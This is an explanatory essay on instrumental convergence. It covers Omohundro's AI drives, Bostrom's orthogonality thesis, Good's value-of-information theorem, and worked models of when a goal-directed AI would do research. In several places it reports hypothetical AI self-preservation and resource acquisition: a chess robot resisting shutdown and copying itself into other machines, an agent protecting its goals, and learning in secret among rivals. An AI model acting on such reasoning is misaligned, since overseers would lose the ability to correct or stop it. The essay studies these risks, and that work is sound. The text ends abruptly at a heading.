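# Why an AI with almost any goal may pursue science and technology that people come to dislike

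## The argument and the ideas it uses

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to adopt many of the same means. Writers on the subject usually count knowledge and better technology among those means. Suppose that engineers give a capable AI system the single task of computing as many digits of pi as possible. How fast it can do this depends on how the materials in its computer conduct electricity, how heat leaves the chip and what energy costs. An agent that plans far enough ahead therefore has reason to study physics, and then to design and build faster computers. It can do this without any curiosity about physics or ill will towards people, who may still object to the power stations and chip factories it builds.

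The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that the pi-computing agent would in many situations have reason to gather physical resources without limit, and that it would turn on humanity if it came to expect more digits from a world without people. Much of the later debate has also been about power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, for instance, treats information and cognitive enhancement as ways for an agent to increase its power to achieve its goals. The argument about science and technology is narrower, since it concerns only two of several means and the harm it predicts need not be catastrophic.

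### Goals, utilities and world models

A goal-directed agent chooses actions because it expects them to bring about certain outcomes. It is an open question whether every sufficiently capable AI system must be such an agent. Tarsney thinks people will probably build agents anyway, because a system that carries out complex plans on its own can replace human labor. A language model by itself is not much of an agent. It becomes more like one when the software around it takes an objective from a user, has the model write a plan, executes the plan and returns the results so the model can revise the plan.

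An agent's final goal is something it wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve something else. For the pi agent, digits are the final goal and a faster computer is an instrumental one. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. A physicist may value an understanding of semiconductors for its own sake, while the pi agent would stop studying them as soon as doing so no longer helped with digits. Here, "want" describes which outcomes a system's choices aim at and makes no claim about whether the system has feelings.

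Economists and computer scientists make the idea of a goal precise with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome to express how much the agent values it. The pi agent's utility function could simply be the number of digits computed by the end. Agents rarely know for certain what an action will lead to, so they need a way to compare gambles, and the standard one is expected utility: the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, for an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*,

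EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × u(*o*).

A hypothetical example shows how wanting to compute digits can lead the agent to do research. The agent has ten years and a computer that produces one trillion digits a year. If it starts computing at once, it ends with 10 trillion digits. If it instead spends the first two years on chip research and computes nothing in that time, it has a 50% chance of getting a machine ten times as fast. It would then produce 80 trillion digits in the remaining eight years if the research succeeds and 8 trillion if it fails. The expected utility of doing the research is therefore 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 8 = 44 trillion, so the agent does it. It would do the research at any chance of success above 1 in 36, or just under 3%. If it had only two years, though, research would leave it no time to compute digits, so it would skip the research.

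Tarsney acknowledges that expected utility maximization is a substantive assumption. It concerns how an agent chooses means to its ends, but it doesn't restrict what those ends are, so the utility function can include digits, paperclips or human happiness.

The probabilities in the example come from the agent's world model, the part of the system that estimates what is true and predicts what would follow from an action. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, described how an agent uses this model in a 2007 talk, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*. The agent considers the consequences of each available action, takes the one that looks best for its goals, observes what happens and updates its world model. He stressed that the utility function and the beliefs are separate parts. If the pi agent learns that its chip research has a 1% chance of success rather than 50%, it changes its plans but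 still cares only about digits.

### The orthogonality thesis

The separation between beliefs and goals leads to the more general claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis and pictured intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes on a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. He deliberately defined intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. Someone who thinks a truly rational being would have to care about others can therefore still accept the thesis, because an agent might be superb at planning but lack whatever else moral insight requires.

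The "almost" covers a few odd cases. A very simple system may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could modify itself might not stay intelligent for long. A more important limit is that the thesis concerns only what is possible, not how likely developers are to build an agent with a strange goal. Bostrom did guess, though, that a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi is probably technically easier to build than one that values human welfare.

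Researchers call a system misaligned when it has goals that the people concerned would not want it to have. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this definition includes even a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. So knowing that a system is misaligned is little help in predicting how much harm it would do.

### From Omohundro to Bostrom

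Omohundro gave the argument its first systematic form. In his September 2007 talk, he argued that more matter, energy, space and time would help a self-improving AI achieve almost any goal. From this he derived four "drives": to use resources efficiently, to preserve itself, to acquire more resources and to be creative by finding new ways to increase utility. His running example was a machine built to play chess that ends up aiming to build a spaceship, because most resources are in space.

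Science and technology come under several of the drives on that list, so invention was part of the argument from the beginning. Omohundro, who first made the argument, viewed invention differently under different drives, but did not regard it as mainly a danger. He considered acquisition the source of most of the frightening scenarios, but counted fusion reactors and space exploration among its good effects. Efficiency pushes a system towards better algorithms and atomically precise hardware, which would give it a reason to develop nanotechnology if none existed. He thought creativity was the most human of the four drives and hoped it might produce music and poetry. The abstract of the companion paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), also attributes new concepts, algorithms, theorems and devices to creativity.

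A few months later, in November 2007, Omohundro posted the better-known paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), on his website. It appeared in the proceedings of the First AGI Conference in February 2008. Its abstract lists a system's drives to model its own operation, improve itself, protect itself, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. The abstract no longer lists creativity as a separate drive, and it defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted." Omohundro presented the paper at a workshop in March 2008 and later published the talk as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). In the talk, he applied the paper's argument to every kind of AI system at the conference, whether its designers had used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He said that a chess robot built without great care would resist anyone who tried to switch it off and would break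 into other machines to copy itself.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later restatement, gave more attention to knowledge of the outside world. In it, Omohundro wrote that systems would be motivated to acquire information by trading for it, spying, breaking in or building better sensors. He presented the motive to develop new ways of using existing resources, such as solar and fusion energy, as the positive side of the same drive.

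By then Bostrom had published the version that most later writers quote. He credited Omohundro with the idea but disliked the word "drive," because it suggests a psychological urge that willpower has to hold back. People have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, he observed, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He used the term "convergent instrumental values" instead, and called the claim that they exist the instrumental convergence thesis. He defined an instrumental value as convergent if attaining it makes an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations." He concluded that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values.

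Bostrom listed five of them:

- self-preservation, since an agent that still exists can usually do more for its goal than one that does not;
- goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent keeps its present final goals, since a future self with other goals would work for something else;
- cognitive enhancement, which covers better reasoning and also many kinds of information;
- technological perfection, the search for more efficient ways to turn inputs into whatever the agent values;
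- resource acquisition.

The argument about science and technology rests on cognitive enhancement and technological perfection. Bostrom added qualifications to both. For information, he could use an existing measure called the value of information, which is how much an agent's expected utility rises if it can learn something before it acts.

Bostrom was interested in the list partly because it could help predict what an AI system far more capable than its makers would do. People might be able to predict its behavior if they knew what goal its designers had successfully given it, or if it were a digital copy of a human brain and inherited human motives. Convergent instrumental values make some prediction possible even when the final goal is unknown. Bostrom warned that one could foresee the pursuit of these values but not the particular actions, since a superintelligence might find plans that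 no human had thought of, perhaps ones that exploit undiscovered physical phenomena.

### How wide is a "wide range"?

Bostrom's definition is vague about how many goals count as a wide range. In one attempt to make this precise, Tarsney imagines drawing an agent's utility function at random, without favoring any outcome in advance or ruling out any region of possible utility functions. Something is then, roughly, a convergent instrumental goal if an instrumentally rational agent with a randomly drawn utility function is more likely than not to pursue it. The randomness represents an observer's ignorance, not a theory of how AI systems get their goals.

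Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, instead considers only goals that have a compact description, such as making paperclips, making diamonds or keeping a single button pressed. If the best strategy for most of these goals is likely to fall within one simply described class, that class is a convergent instrumental strategy. Strategies that begin with physics research could be such a class.

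The two counts could give different results, because most ways of assigning numbers to outcomes have no short description. Both counts also cover a different set of goals from the one that AI developers will actually put into their systems, on purpose or by accident. A result about most possible goals therefore applies to real systems only to the extent that their goals resemble the ones counted.

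### The argument in five claims

With these terms in place, the argument comes to this:

1. Knowledge of the world is useful for almost any final goal.
2. Better technology is useful for almost any final goal.
3. Capable goal-directed agents will pursue what is useful to them, and so will do science and build technology for ends of their own.
4. The results will often be bad by human standards.
5. A more accurate world model does not by itself prevent this.

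Each of these steps can fail separately. Philosophers have most criticized the step from usefulness to pursuit. Bostrom's definition makes this step with the word "implying," where Thorstad splits it into the claim that something would help with an agent's goal and the claim that the agent will pursue it. The first can be true without the second, since most agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the rest to one. Thorstad also distinguishes a much stronger claim, that agents would pursue such things to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument about science and technology does not need that claim, because an outcome that humanity survives, such as an AI-run factory poisoning a river, can still be bad by human standards.

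Agents might also do a great deal of research for their own ends and produce mostly things that people like. Bostrom allowed that in some circumstances an agent would best serve an alien goal by promoting human welfare, though he thought it dangerous to rely on those circumstances lasting. Technology can also turn out badly when humans invent it, or when an obedient AI system invents it at their request, so the prediction of bad results could come true even if no AI system ever pursued an end of its own.

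Unlike the other four claims, the claim about world models answers an objection, which is that a system that understood the world well enough would also understand what people care about and act on it. If the objection is right, the other four claims might still hold for agents with an incomplete understanding of the world, but the danger would shrink as their understanding improved. The usual ground for rejecting the objection is the orthogonality thesis, which allows for an agent that knows exactly what people value and computes digits of pi regardless. However, the thesis doesn't establish how likely anyone is to build such an agent.

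## Why knowledge helps almost any goal

An agent that learns something before it acts can still do whatever it would have done otherwise. It switches to a better action if the information points to one, and ignores the information if it is useless. So information that takes no time or resources to get should never make an agent worse off on average. The statistician I. J. Good proved a precise version of this in 1967. His proof works for every utility function, whether the agent cares about digits of pi or human happiness.

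Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Someone about to bet on a horse called Eclipse could estimate its chances from the single fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from everything known about the race. Ayer asked why we should prefer the estimate based on more evidence, when each may be correct given the evidence behind it. Good answered that the estimate based on more evidence leads to decisions with higher expected utility. Frank Ramsey had already proved a version of this in the 1920s, in a note published long after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931, and the statistician L. J. Savage had proved the theorem independently in 1954.

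### What a test is worth

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions, A and B, without knowing which of two states the world is in. State 1 has a probability of 0.6 and state 2 has a probability of 0.4. Action A is worth 10 in state 1, B is worth 10 in state 2, and each is worth nothing otherwise. The agent expects 6 from A and 4 from B, so it chooses A. If it could find out the state first, it would always choose correctly and get 10, so perfect information is worth 4 to this agent.

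Most tests are imperfect. Suppose the agent can run one that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever state the world is in. The table shows how much each choice adds to the agent's expected utility after each result. For example, the chance that the world is in state 1 and the test result is correct is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A is worth 10 in that case, so it adds 0.48 × 10 = 4.8.

| | Result points to state 1 | Result points to state 2 | Total |
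|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose A | 4.8 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Always choose B | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Choose whichever is better after the result | 4.8 | 3.2 | 8 |

The test raises the agent's expected utility from 6 to 8 because it lets the agent choose A after one result and B after the other. An agent without the test cannot carry out this plan, which fits Tarsney's treatment of information as a kind of power. The agent should therefore be willing to give up as much as 2 units of utility to run the test.

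Suppose another agent has exactly the opposite preferences, so that A is worth nothing in state 1 and 10 in state 2, and B the reverse. Without information, it chooses B and expects 6, but it expects 8 with the test and 10 with perfect information. The two agents would disagree about which action to take, but they have the same reason to run the test.

An agent has no reason to run the test if A is better than B for it in both states, since it would choose A even with perfect information. A test can also be worthless because it is too unreliable. If the test in the table were right only 55% of the time, the first agent would still think state 1 more likely than not after a result pointing to state 2. It would choose A whatever the result and expect 6, the same as without the test.

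### The proof

The general proof follows the table. Write *g*(*a*, *e*) for the probability of a test result *e* multiplied by the expected utility of action *a* once the agent has seen that result. An agent that acts blind has to pick one row of the table, so the best it can expect is the largest row total:

max over *a* of Σ *g*(*a*, *e*), where the sum runs over all results *e*.

An agent that looks first can pick the best entry in each column, so it expects

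Σ [max over *a* of *g*(*a*, *e*)].

The proof that the second quantity is never smaller takes three steps:

1. Call the action that the agent would choose blind *a*\*.
2. After any result *e*, the best available action is at least as good as *a*\*, because *a*\* is still available. So the largest *g*(*a*, *e*) in each column is at least *g*(*a*\*, *e*).
3. Add this up over all the results. The left side becomes the expected utility of looking first, and the right side becomes the expected utility of acting blind.

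*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) describes the same comparison as the average of the maximums against the maximum average. The two are equal only if *a*\* is still a best action after every possible result. Their difference is the value of the information.

The proof doesn't depend on what the agent values. However, the theorem only shows that knowledge can't have negative value, and for many goals its value might be exactly zero. Drawing a utility function at random, as Tarsney does, gives a rough idea of how many. Suppose there are two actions, and each combination of an action and a state gets its own utility, drawn independently. With two states, half the time the same action is better in both, so knowing the state is useless for half of all goals. With ten states, the chance that the same action is better in all of them is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. Knowing the state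 would then be of some use for 511 goals in 512, though for many of them the gain would be tiny. Real goals are also less random than this. The pi agent is indifferent to most differences between outcomes, so more facts would be useless to it than to an agent with random utilities.

The theorem applies to more than laboratory tests. Good counted looking something up in one's own records as an observation. Skyrms shows in *The Value of Knowledge* that the result also holds when an agent changes its mind just by thinking, as long as the agent regards the coming change as learning. This means that its present probability must equal the average of the probabilities it might end up with, weighted by how likely each is. The 80% test meets this condition. It has a 0.56 chance of raising the probability of state 1 to about 0.86 and a 0.44 chance of lowering it to about 0.27, which gives a weighted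 average of 0.6, the original probability. So the argument covers theoretical work as well as experiments, provided that the thinking uses few resources.

It may even extend to an agent's own values. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves a similar theorem for agents that are unsure what they value. In its example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, until they work out that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Under fairly broad conditions, an agent that may discover such distinctions can expect to gain by pausing to look for them.

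These guarantees concern averages, and a test can easily make things worse in a particular case. If the world is in state 1, the blind agent gets 10 for certain, while the agent that follows the 80% test expects only 8, because the test is wrong one time in five. If the world is in state 2, the blind agent gets nothing and the agent that tests expects 8. An agent that maximizes expected utility will still use the test, because the possible gain in state 2 outweighs the possible loss in state 1, even though state 1 is more likely. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, argues that the gains do not always offset the risk of misleading evidence, and that it can then be rational to stop looking.

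### Why learning takes experiments

Unlike the information discussed so far, much of what an agent needs to know is not recorded anywhere, and the agent can learn it only by trying something and seeing what happens.

Suppose an agent has a method that succeeds 60% of the time and comes across a new one. It considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely for the new method (a uniform prior). It could use the old method for years without learning anything about the new one.

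The new method has a 50% chance of succeeding on its first trial, so trying it once instead of using the old method lowers the agent's expected number of successes on that trial by 0.1. With a uniform prior, the agent raises its estimate of the new method's success rate to 2/3 after one success and lowers it to 1/3 after one failure. It therefore keeps the new method if the trial succeeds and goes back to the old one if it fails. Each later use then succeeds with an average probability of 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.6, or about 0.633, compared with 0.6 if the agent had kept using the old method.

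If the agent will use a method ten times in all, trying the new one first gives it 0.5 + 9 × 0.633 = 6.2 expected successes, compared with 6.0 if it sticks with the old one. With only two uses, trying the new method gives it 1.13 expected successes, compared with 1.2, so it should stick with the old one. The two plans tie at four uses, and trying the new method is better from five uses on. An agent that kept watching its results and could still switch back later would do slightly better, so it would benefit from trying the new method even with four uses.

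How much an agent should experiment thus depends on how far ahead its goal reaches and how often it will face the same choice. An agent that must deliver a result this afternoon should mostly use what it already knows, but one that will be computing digits for centuries can make up for many failed trials by using what it learns.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested whether a system would learn to explore if they rewarded it only for results. They adapted a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to choose repeatedly among three options that paid out at unknown rates, like slot machines. The rates stayed the same for a random number of rounds and then changed. The model got no bonus for trying unfamiliar options. Its score was 0 if it did no better than choosing at random and 1 if it matched an agent that knows the rates. It scored 0.70 when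 the rates lasted an average of 30 rounds, 0.51 when they averaged 10 and 0.33 when they averaged 3. When they averaged one round, it scored 0.04, which was indistinguishable from chance. It also fell to chance when the researchers cut its memory from 1,024 tokens (small pieces of text) to 32.

Some of that decline was inevitable, because past experience hardly helps an agent when the rates keep changing. The score at 30 rounds is more informative. It was higher than the 0.61 scored by Thompson sampling, a standard method with exploration built in, so a system can apparently learn to explore well from reward alone.

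Rentschler and Roberts had also expected that exploration would require training that credits early choices with the rewards they bring in later rounds. When they removed that credit, the model did about as well as before on the slot machines, but its score fell from 0.67 to 0.41 on a harder task, finding its way across a grid with holes in it. Their explanation is that the model varies its choices while it has little evidence and varies them less as evidence accumulates. This works like exploration even though the training never credited a choice with later rewards. A system may therefore try new things without having worked out that doing so is useful.

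### When more knowledge does not help

Bostrom qualified his claim about cognitive enhancement in several ways. The most ordinary is that knowledge takes time and effort to acquire, and uses storage and processing power afterwards. An agent may prefer to know less if that saves enough of these resources. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

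Knowledge also has no value to an agent if it is irrelevant to every decision the agent will make. This applies even to some basic improvements in reasoning. If an agent's probabilities break the rules of probability theory, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that each look good but together guarantee a loss. Philosophers often cite this as a reason to have consistent beliefs. Bostrom replied that an agent that never bets, or doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, loses little by leaving its beliefs inconsistent and saves the effort of repairing them.

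An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own. If human engineers will design faster chips for the pi agent whenever it asks, it has less reason to study semiconductors. But it still benefits from their research, so it has a reason to keep them working. And once an agent knows more than every expert in a field, it can get new answers only by doing research itself or helping others do it.

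Other exceptions come from assumptions in the proof that are easy to miss. One is that observing something does not change it. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is, which uses it up. Another is that the agent trusts itself to learn correctly and then choose well. A prisoner has no reason to observe anything if he expects his captor to insert a worm into his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes.

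Some agents would rather not know certain things. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. The reader prefers the novel for its suspense, so has good reason to turn down a free summary that names the villain. Bradley and Steele would say that the summary isn't really free, since knowing the ending makes the novel less enjoyable. On that reading the theorem holds, but it applies only to agents for which knowledge has no direct effect on what they value. The pi agent is one, since no fact it could learn would make a digit worth less.

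#### When others react to what an agent knows

The theorem faces a more serious problem when other agents are involved. As London and Mohseni note, the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that acquiring information can leave people worse off because of how others respond to it.

Insurance is a simple example. Suppose two merchants each own a warehouse, and both know that exactly one of the warehouses will burn down, with equal chances. For each merchant, keeping everything is worth 10, ending up with half is worth 8, and losing everything is worth 0. If neither knows whose warehouse will burn, they agree to share the loss and each gets 8. Now suppose one merchant can find out in advance for free, and the other knows that she has done so. If she learns that his warehouse will burn, she refuses to share. If she still wants to share, he can infer that hers will burn, so he refuses. They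 never reach a deal, so her expected utility before she looks is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is 3 less than if neither merchant could find out.

The result changes if she can look without his knowing. She then shares the loss when her own warehouse is going to burn, which gives her 8, and declines to share when his is, which gives her 10. Her average is 9, better than the 8 she gets by staying ignorant. So his awareness of her knowledge hurts her, not the knowledge itself. An agent among rivals may have reason to avoid learning things openly and a stronger reason to learn them in secret. Bostrom made the more general point that the usual model of information assumes agents are not transparent to one another.

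Information may also harm an agent when someone can predict its choices. In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist works out which of two boxes an agent would pick if it had no evidence favoring either, and puts $1 in that box. The agent can therefore expect to get the dollar if it chooses without further evidence. Someone else then offers it a note that identifies the box with the dollar with 90% reliability. If the agent reads the note, it will follow it, and its expected payoff will drop to $0.90.

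The theorem can also fail because of how an agent evaluates its actions. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the action that would be the best news. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box that contains $1,000. A good predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected it to take both. An evidential agent takes only the closed box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. Skyrms points out that it would also turn down a free look inside the closed box, even if the predictor had taken the offer into account. After looking, it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and looking and then taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty.

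#### When an agent has no exact probabilities

Good assumed that an agent has one exact probability for everything. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008) that the theorem can fail without this assumption. Bradley and Steele give an example with two urns of ten marbles each. The agent knows that ten of the marbles are black and ten are white but has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss decides which urn a marble will be drawn from. The agent may bet that the marble will be black, winning 3 if it is and losing 1 if it isn't.

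Before the agent learns which urn the coin selected, the probability of black is exactly one half, and the bet has an expected value of 1. If it learns that the marble will come from, say, the first urn, that urn might contain no black marbles or ten, so the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the expected value of the bet anything from −1 to 3. An agent that always judges an option by its worst expected value would now refuse the bet and get nothing. If it foresees this, it will pay any amount less than 1 to avoid learning which urn the coin selected.

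Bradley and Steele think that no rational agent should have to pay to avoid free evidence. They defend a more permissive decision rule, under which an agent with inexact probabilities may sometimes do so but never has to. The exception therefore depends on both how cautious the agent is and how vague its beliefs are.

### How much science the theorem supports

Most research on materials, energy or computer hardware avoids the more unusual exceptions, since studying silicon, for example, does not change its properties. For these subjects, the main limits are relevance and the resources required. The theorem supports seeking knowledge only when it could change a decision and the improvement would be worth more than the resources spent.

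For the pi agent, this would include semiconductor physics, the price of electricity and whether people are about to switch the agent off, but probably not the social life of dinosaurs. A paperclip maker would share much of the pi agent's interest in energy and people, but it would want to know more about steel. The theorem on its own shows only that each agent has reason to learn something. To conclude that agents with different goals would study the same things, we must also assume that some facts matter to nearly all plans. That seems plausible for basic physics and the behavior of powerful neighbors, but less so for most specialized fields.

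It is often hard to tell in advance which facts will matter, but research that will probably fail can still be worth doing. The pi agent, for example, would do chip research with a 3% chance of success if it had ten years left, but not if it had two. Speculative research is therefore most attractive to agents whose goals reach far into the future. Bostrom described an extreme case in which an agent with fairly unbounded goals is in a position to become the first superintelligence, and so perhaps to shape the whole future. Such an agent would place a very high value on improving its own thinking.

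Unless it valued knowledge for its own sake, even that agent would have no reason to continue an investigation once none of the results it had the resources to obtain would change what it does.

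## Why better technology helps almost any goal

Knowledge helps an agent choose among its available actions, and technology adds new ones. In Bostrom's basic sense, better technology lets an agent get more of what it values from the same inputs. For the pi agent, the inputs are chips, electricity and time, and the output is digits of pi. An algorithm that needs half as many steps per digit doubles the number of digits the same computer produces in a year. An agent that builds physical things might want to make a wider range of structures, make them faster and more reliably, or use less energy and cheaper materials.

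If a tool took no resources or effort to get and use, the proof about free information would apply to it almost unchanged, since an agent with a new tool can still do everything it could do before. But the gain may be zero, and Bostrom notes that real technology takes resources and effort to acquire, learn and integrate with what is already in use. He adds that whether the benefits outweigh these demands depends on whose goals are used to judge them, so handloom weavers could have good reason to oppose mechanized looms.

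Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, included technology in a mathematical model of an agent that acts in several regions of a universe. In the model, a technology is itself a resource, and holding it allows the agent to exchange some resources for others, much as a furnace lets its owner turn ore and coal into iron. They call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it needs resources to start but doesn't permanently use any up. For example, solar panels take energy to make but later return it. They proved that if an agent doesn't care what happens in some region, and a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere than it could with no outside resources, then every optimal plan includes extracting resources from that region.

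The proof puts few limits on the agent's goal, but it assumes the agent already knows the laws of physics and cares only about the final state of the universe. Such an agent has nothing to discover and loses nothing by taking its time. The theorem therefore supports inventing technology less directly than it supports using technology that yields more resources than it uses up.

### Efficiency and creativity

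Two of the drives on Omohundro's 2007 list, efficiency and creativity, lead to invention. He expected creativity to produce innovation particularly in systems with open-ended goals. In his abstract, he attributes optimized algorithms to efficiency and new algorithms to creativity, but the two drives differ little. The pi agent might speed up its existing formula or find one that needs fewer steps, and its reason would be the same.

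Some gains from efficiency come from dividing existing resources better. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, described two programs that share a fixed amount of memory. Each runs faster with more memory, but each extra unit helps less than the one before. To minimize the total running time, a system should divide the memory so that one more unit would speed up both programs equally. If one program would gain more, the system should move memory to it from the other. Omohundro called this the resource balance principle and applied it to processors, networks and the sizes of the heart and lungs.

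Larger gains would require new hardware. Omohundro thought that power would be the main limit on advanced computers. Erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A reversible computation avoids releasing most of this heat because it keeps enough information to run backwards. The computer finds the answer, copies it and then undoes the rest of the work, leaving only the heat from the copying. With a fixed power supply, an agent could in principle do far more computing this way, whether its goal was to calculate digits or find a cure.

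Omohundro described one way to make atomically precise hardware, a one-kilogram machine designed by the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler that would make about a kilogram of products an hour, including copies of itself. Drexler, who was in the audience, objected that Omohundro was overstating what the machine could do. The general argument does not depend on this machine. Bostrom also left room for other technologies when he wrote that molecular nanotechnology "or some alternative still more capable" manufacturing technology would serve an extremely wide range of goals.

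An AI system can also improve itself. Omohundro considered self-improvement especially valuable because it makes every later action more effective, including later research. But in his 2008 talk, he warned that a change that subtly altered a system's goals could ruin its whole future, as judged by its current goals. He therefore expected systems to study themselves in detail before changing themselves.

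That study also takes time, so Omohundro argued that an agent should stop planning once acting has a higher expected utility than more thought. He cited an algorithm that Marcus Hutter published in 2002, which runs the best program it has found for a problem while it searches for a proof that another program is faster. On large enough problems, the algorithm takes at most about five times as long as the fastest possible program. Omohundro did not think the result was directly practical, but it shows that a system can keep looking for better methods without putting off its work indefinitely.

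### What three different agents would invent

Suppose that one agent makes paperclips, another computes pi, and a third tries to cure a disease. All three work on a large scale and have decades ahead of them. The table lists some inventions they might consider.

| Invention | Paperclip agent | Pi agent | Disease agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper electricity | Runs steelworks | Runs computers | Runs laboratories |
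| Faster computers | Plan and control factories | Compute digits | Simulate molecules |
| Precise automated manufacturing | Makes clips and machinery | Makes chips | Makes instruments and drugs |
| Faster wire-bending machine | Makes more clips | Little or no use | Little or no use |
| Better formula for pi | Little or no use | Gives more digits | Little or no use |
| Earlier test for the disease | Little or no use | Little or no use | Finds patients sooner |

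The inventions that all three want are several steps away from any final goal. Electricity is useful for making machines, which are useful for making almost anything else. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls something similar in evolution a "good trick." Eyesight is an example, because it helps animals in nearly all environments. A summary of Bostrom's argument, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, compares convergent instrumental goals to these tricks.

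Agents that want the same kind of invention may still want different versions of it. In Omohundro's account, a system that designs its own hardware starts from the problems it expects to solve. The pi agent would want chips good at arithmetic with extremely long numbers, and the disease agent might prefer chips good at simulating proteins. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, in a passage that Thorstad quotes, list "technological development" among the things that are useful for almost any final goal. Their claim is more plausible for general fields such as energy and computing than for particular devices.

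The overlap also shrinks when the agents have less time. A pi agent with one afternoon and a laptop might look for a better formula, but it would have no reason to design a power station.

### When research pays

A simple model shows how much time an agent needs. Suppose an agent has *H* periods and produces one unit of output in each, which could be a paperclip or a trillion digits. It can instead spend the first *T* periods inventing a tool, producing nothing in that time, and then produce *m* units in each remaining period. Without research, it ends with *H* units. With research, it has *H* − *T* productive periods and ends with *m*(*H* − *T*). Research therefore pays if

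*m*(*H* − *T*) > *H*, which is the same as *H* > *mT* / (*m* − 1).

If the research takes 20 periods and doubles output, the break-even horizon is 2 × 20 / 1 = 40 periods. An agent with 100 periods produces 2 × 80 = 160 units if it does the research and 100 if it doesn't. An agent with 30 periods produces 2 × 10 = 20 units with the research and 30 without, so it should skip the research.

A tool that multiplied output by ten would lower the break-even horizon to about 22 periods. The horizon must always be longer than 20 periods, because the agent needs some time to use what it has invented. A tool that raised output by only 10% would be worth inventing only if the horizon were longer than 220 periods. Any improvement is worthwhile if the horizon is long enough, so an agent with a very distant horizon has reason to pursue even small ones.

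Omohundro made the same argument in words in 2013. An efficiency improvement takes resources only once, but its benefits last for the system's lifetime, so the sooner the system makes it, the better. In the example with 100 periods, each period of ordinary work done before the research produces one unit instead of the two it would produce afterward, so if the research is worth doing at all, the agent should do it first.

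The agent may also want to invent more than one tool. If each further doubling takes another 20 periods, an agent with 100 periods ends with 160 units if it invents one tool, 240 if it invents two and 320 if it invents three. A fourth also gives 320, and a fifth leaves no time to produce anything. So the agent would spend at least 60 of its 100 periods on research. This assumes that each doubling is as easy as the last, but the easiest improvements may come first.

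#### If the research might fail

Let *p* be the probability that the research succeeds, and suppose that failure leaves the agent with its old method. On average, each remaining period then produces *pm* + (1 − *p*) units, so research pays if

(*H* − *T*) × (1 + *p*(*m* − 1)) > *H*.

If an agent has 100 periods and spends 20 of them on research that could double its output per period, the chance of success must be above 25% for the research to be worthwhile. With 1,000 periods and the same 20 spent on research, a chance just over 2% is enough. The same formula gives the 1-in-36 threshold for the pi agent's chip research.

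An agent that can recognize failure early can take bigger risks. Suppose it learns after five periods whether the research will succeed and can give up if it won't. It then loses 5 units on a failed project instead of 20. With 100 periods, the research is now worthwhile at any chance of success above 1 in 13, or about 8%. An early test of a research project is therefore valuable to the agent.

#### If later results count for less

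Some agents may care less about later results than earlier ones. Suppose each period's output counts for a fraction *d* of what it would have counted one period earlier, and the agent never has to stop. Without research, its output is worth 1 + *d* + *d*² + …, which adds up to 1 / (1 − *d*). With research, it starts *T* periods late but produces *m* times as much per period, which is worth *md*ᵀ / (1 − *d*). The agent therefore produces more value with research if *md*ᵀ > 1.

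If research takes 20 periods to produce a doubling, it gives the agent more value than starting work at once only if the agent discounts the future by less than about 3.4% per period. At a 1% discount rate, research gives 1.64 times as much value, but at 5% it gives only 0.72 times as much, even though the agent has unlimited time. An agent with a long future therefore has a reason to do research first only if it cares enough about that future.

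A constant risk of being switched off has the same effect as discounting. If people have a 5% chance of switching the agent off in each period, it should skip this research even if it values all digits equally. A lower risk would give it more reason to begin long projects.

All these calculations assume that the agent must stop its ordinary work to do research. If it can use spare computers, it gives up less of that work. It may also be able to buy the tool, or wait for someone else to invent it.

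### Why even an unrivalled agent might hold back

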